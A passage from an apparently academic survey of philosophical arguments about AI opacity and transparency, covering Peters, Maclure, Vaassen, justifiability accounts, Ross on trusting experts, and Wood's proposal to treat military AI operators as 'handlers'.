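Peters also questions whether people and AI systems are equally opaque. People may be wrong about why they made a decision, but once they give a reason, others expect them to act on it and criticise them if they don't. In follow-up experiments, people deceived about the photographs later chose the face they had defended over the one they had originally preferred. In another study, false feedback changed some people's opinions on policy, and the change lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

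Suppose a separate explanation program attributes a person's reoffending score to age, but the score depended on ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the records. Similar explanations will also be wrong until a programmer corrects them. An official who gives the same false explanation will feel some pressure to base the next decision on age. The official's explanation can become more accurate over time because it influences later decisions, while the program's explanation does not affect the model that produces the scores.

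Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and allows that AI may be more accurate overall. Even so, the benefit goes to later cases, not to the person whom the official judged by ethnicity. Social pressure works only if someone sees enough decisions to notice an inconsistency. Peters infers that people's stated reasons are mostly reliable because people are rarely criticized for such inconsistency, but the criticism might be rare because few people check. The contrast between humans and AI is also less clear for language models that write out their reasoning before answering, since the text can influence the answer, though a reason given in one case doesn't bind the model in the next.

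Jocelyn Maclure, whose work Peters discusses, makes an objection that relies more on institutions than on individuals. Courts and professions subject human decisions to rules, reviews and appeals, which can partly make up for people's poor knowledge of their own minds. A government could set up similar checks for software, but the reviewers would need records of the software's decisions.

The double-standard argument is still a good reason not to demand a complete causal account of every decision software makes, because no doctor or judge could give one for their own, but it doesn't show that software needs no more scrutiny than people do. The photograph experiments suggest that people should examine human decisions more carefully too.

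### Planning a life around a decision

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, defends transparency on the grounds of autonomy, the ability to shape one's life according to one's own plans, rather than trust. In the paper's example, a government selects all its employees with GOV-1, a program that chooses better candidates than any human team or rival program. GOV-1 is fair, applicants can ask for a review that doesn't use AI, and the government answers for any mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers to its questionnaire. This reduces the autonomy of a student who wants a government job, because the student can't tell whether to aim for higher grades, study abroad or stay in the student union, and can't weigh any of these against family and friends.

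In Vaassen's account, a system is opaque to a person to the extent that they can't grasp what causes its results. Something counts as a cause if changing it, and nothing else, would change the result or its probability. People who find a system opaque in this sense therefore don't know how to influence it, and they are less responsible for the result. For example, it is harder to blame someone for not getting a job if they couldn't find out what the job required.

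This argument gives an independent reason for transparency, which would hold even if GOV-1's record were perfect. It doesn't support premise 3, because that record might still justify complete trust in GOV-1's choices. The argument is strongest for decisions about jobs, loans and bail. It is weaker for a patient with suspected pneumonia, who wants a correct diagnosis and has little use for advice on how to change the score.

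Autonomy also requires much less than an explanation of the weights. A rejected applicant gains nothing from learning that one numbered node activated another. Vaassen proposes recording how changes in the input affect the output, which can be done without examining the model's internal workings. The EU's top court has since suggested a similar explanation for people whom lenders turn down.

An explanation has to suit the person who receives it. Software might identify moving to another postcode as the smallest change that would get a family a mortgage, when finding a better-paid job would be easier for them. Vaassen therefore thinks people should hear about a wider range of realistic options, but leaves open whether this is feasible. Publishing GOV-1's criteria might also let applicants game it, so a government might have to choose between accuracy and autonomy.

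### Good reasons and real causes

Some philosophers think these goals require a different property, justifiability, which is a system's ability to help people understand why a decision is correct. The reasons the system gives don't have to be the ones that produced the decision. In one version, a second program writes an argument for an opaque model's recommendation, using medical evidence, ethics and the patient's values.

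Suppose a man with late-stage cancer has to choose between chemotherapy and palliative care. His doctor favours chemotherapy, but a reliable program recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnic group. If he learns only that his ethnic group was a factor, he may reject the advice as prejudiced. But his ethnic group is correlated with things that matter to the decision. Meals with his community are central to his life, and chemotherapy would probably stop him enjoying food. Hearing that reason would help him decide, whereas a description of the program's calculation could mislead him. Similarly, a court hearing an appeal examines whether the judge's stated reasons support the ruling and doesn't investigate the judge's psychology.

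A bad decision may come with a good argument. Suppose a bank's program rejects a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, on the grounds that people with his income need 720. That threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, but the program rejects similar white applicants only below 660. Nobody could detect the bias from one rejection. Supporters of justifiability reply that auditors should compare the reasons given in many cases. This could work, but the auditors would need access to the bank's decisions, which is a form of transparency.

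Supporters also expect arguments for wrong decisions to contain mistakes that an expert can spot. In the experiment on skin images, a language model's arguments for wrong diagnoses misled members of the public, which gives some reason to doubt that non-experts, at least, would spot such mistakes.

Justifiability would help a patient discussing treatment or a borrower challenging a refusal. If a competent person reviews the argument and makes the final decision, it can replace an account of how the model reached its result. Even then, it can't replace evidence that the model is reliable or records of how it treats different people. It would help the student only if government recruiters followed the standards they cited.

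### Trusting an expert

Most people can't follow a specialist's reasoning, yet they reasonably rely on it. Someone who leaves home before a hurricane doesn't check the meteorologists' calculations. In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) suggests using this relationship as a guide to relying on opaque AI. Adapting work by the philosopher John Hardwig, Ross proposes three conditions for relying on an opaque model in an ethically significant task. The first is that neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the required scale, the second is that transparent models can't practically do it, and the third is that people can't explain the opaque model in the time available. The benefits must also outweigh the harm from failure. These conditions exclude some systems already in use. For example, transparent models predict reoffending about as well as opaque ones, so an opaque bail score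 would fail the second condition.

Laypeople have help in judging experts' competence. Medical boards license doctors and can withdraw their licences, and agreement among independent experts is further evidence that they are right. Ross hopes for similar institutions for AI, but admits that the existing ones earned trust over a long history that AI lacks. One suggestion is to measure a model's experience in epochs, which are complete passes through its training data. Epochs are a poor substitute for years in practice because they repeat the same examples, while a doctor keeps seeing new patients.

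Ross also suggests building several models with different designs and training data, and checking whether they agree. Agreement would be useful evidence, but the models could still share a fault, such as recognising chest drains instead of collapsed lungs.

A surgeon's reasoning is opaque to patients but much less so to other surgeons, who can question a decision and judge the answer. Nobody can yet do the same with a large neural network, so whoever certifies it has to depend on its data, tests and failures. As with surgeons, patients can reasonably rely on a competent and independent certifier without understanding the system themselves, but this doesn't reduce what the developer has to show the certifier.

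### Handling AI like a dog

Soldiers sometimes trust dogs with their lives, although they can't inspect the dogs' minds. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people in fields such as medicine and war should similarly act as "handlers" of opaque, autonomous AI rather than as users. Wood points out that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. The trust comes from familiarity. An experienced handler has a sense of when a dog is likely to misbehave.

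Handlers would work with a military AI system from its training onwards. They would learn what data it trains on and what mistakes it makes, and would try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether using the system was safe and lawful, and bear responsibility for what it did. After a mission, they would help technicians investigate errors and have a say in any retraining. This would make clear who is responsible for a mistake, whereas critics of autonomous weapons fear that nobody would be responsible.

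A good record also has to measure the right thing. Wood describes a system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but does not account for nearby civilians. Another system that holds fire when civilians are at risk would hit fewer vehicles and look less reliable by that measure, but it could still be the better system.

Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. A networked AI system can spread one mistake to many weapons at once. AI systems make mistakes because of programming errors, bad data or enemy interference, rather than out of fear or frenzy as dogs do. Soldiers may also become too attached to machines meant to be expendable, and one soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

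It is unclear how well familiarity with a system could replace transparency. A handler can learn to recognise the signs that a dog is nervous, but a neural network may fail without warning. Retraining the network can make a handler's experience out of date, and handlers are unlikely to learn to predict failures that almost never happen. Researchers could test whether familiarity helps by comparing how well experienced handlers and newcomers predict a system's errors in unfamiliar conditions.

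The proposal replaces knowledge of a model's inner workings with long experience of its behaviour, but it requires a good deal of openness in other respects. Handlers need to see the training data, the errors and the repairs, and to be present while developers are still building the system. An army that bought a finished product from a secretive vendor couldn't train handlers this way.
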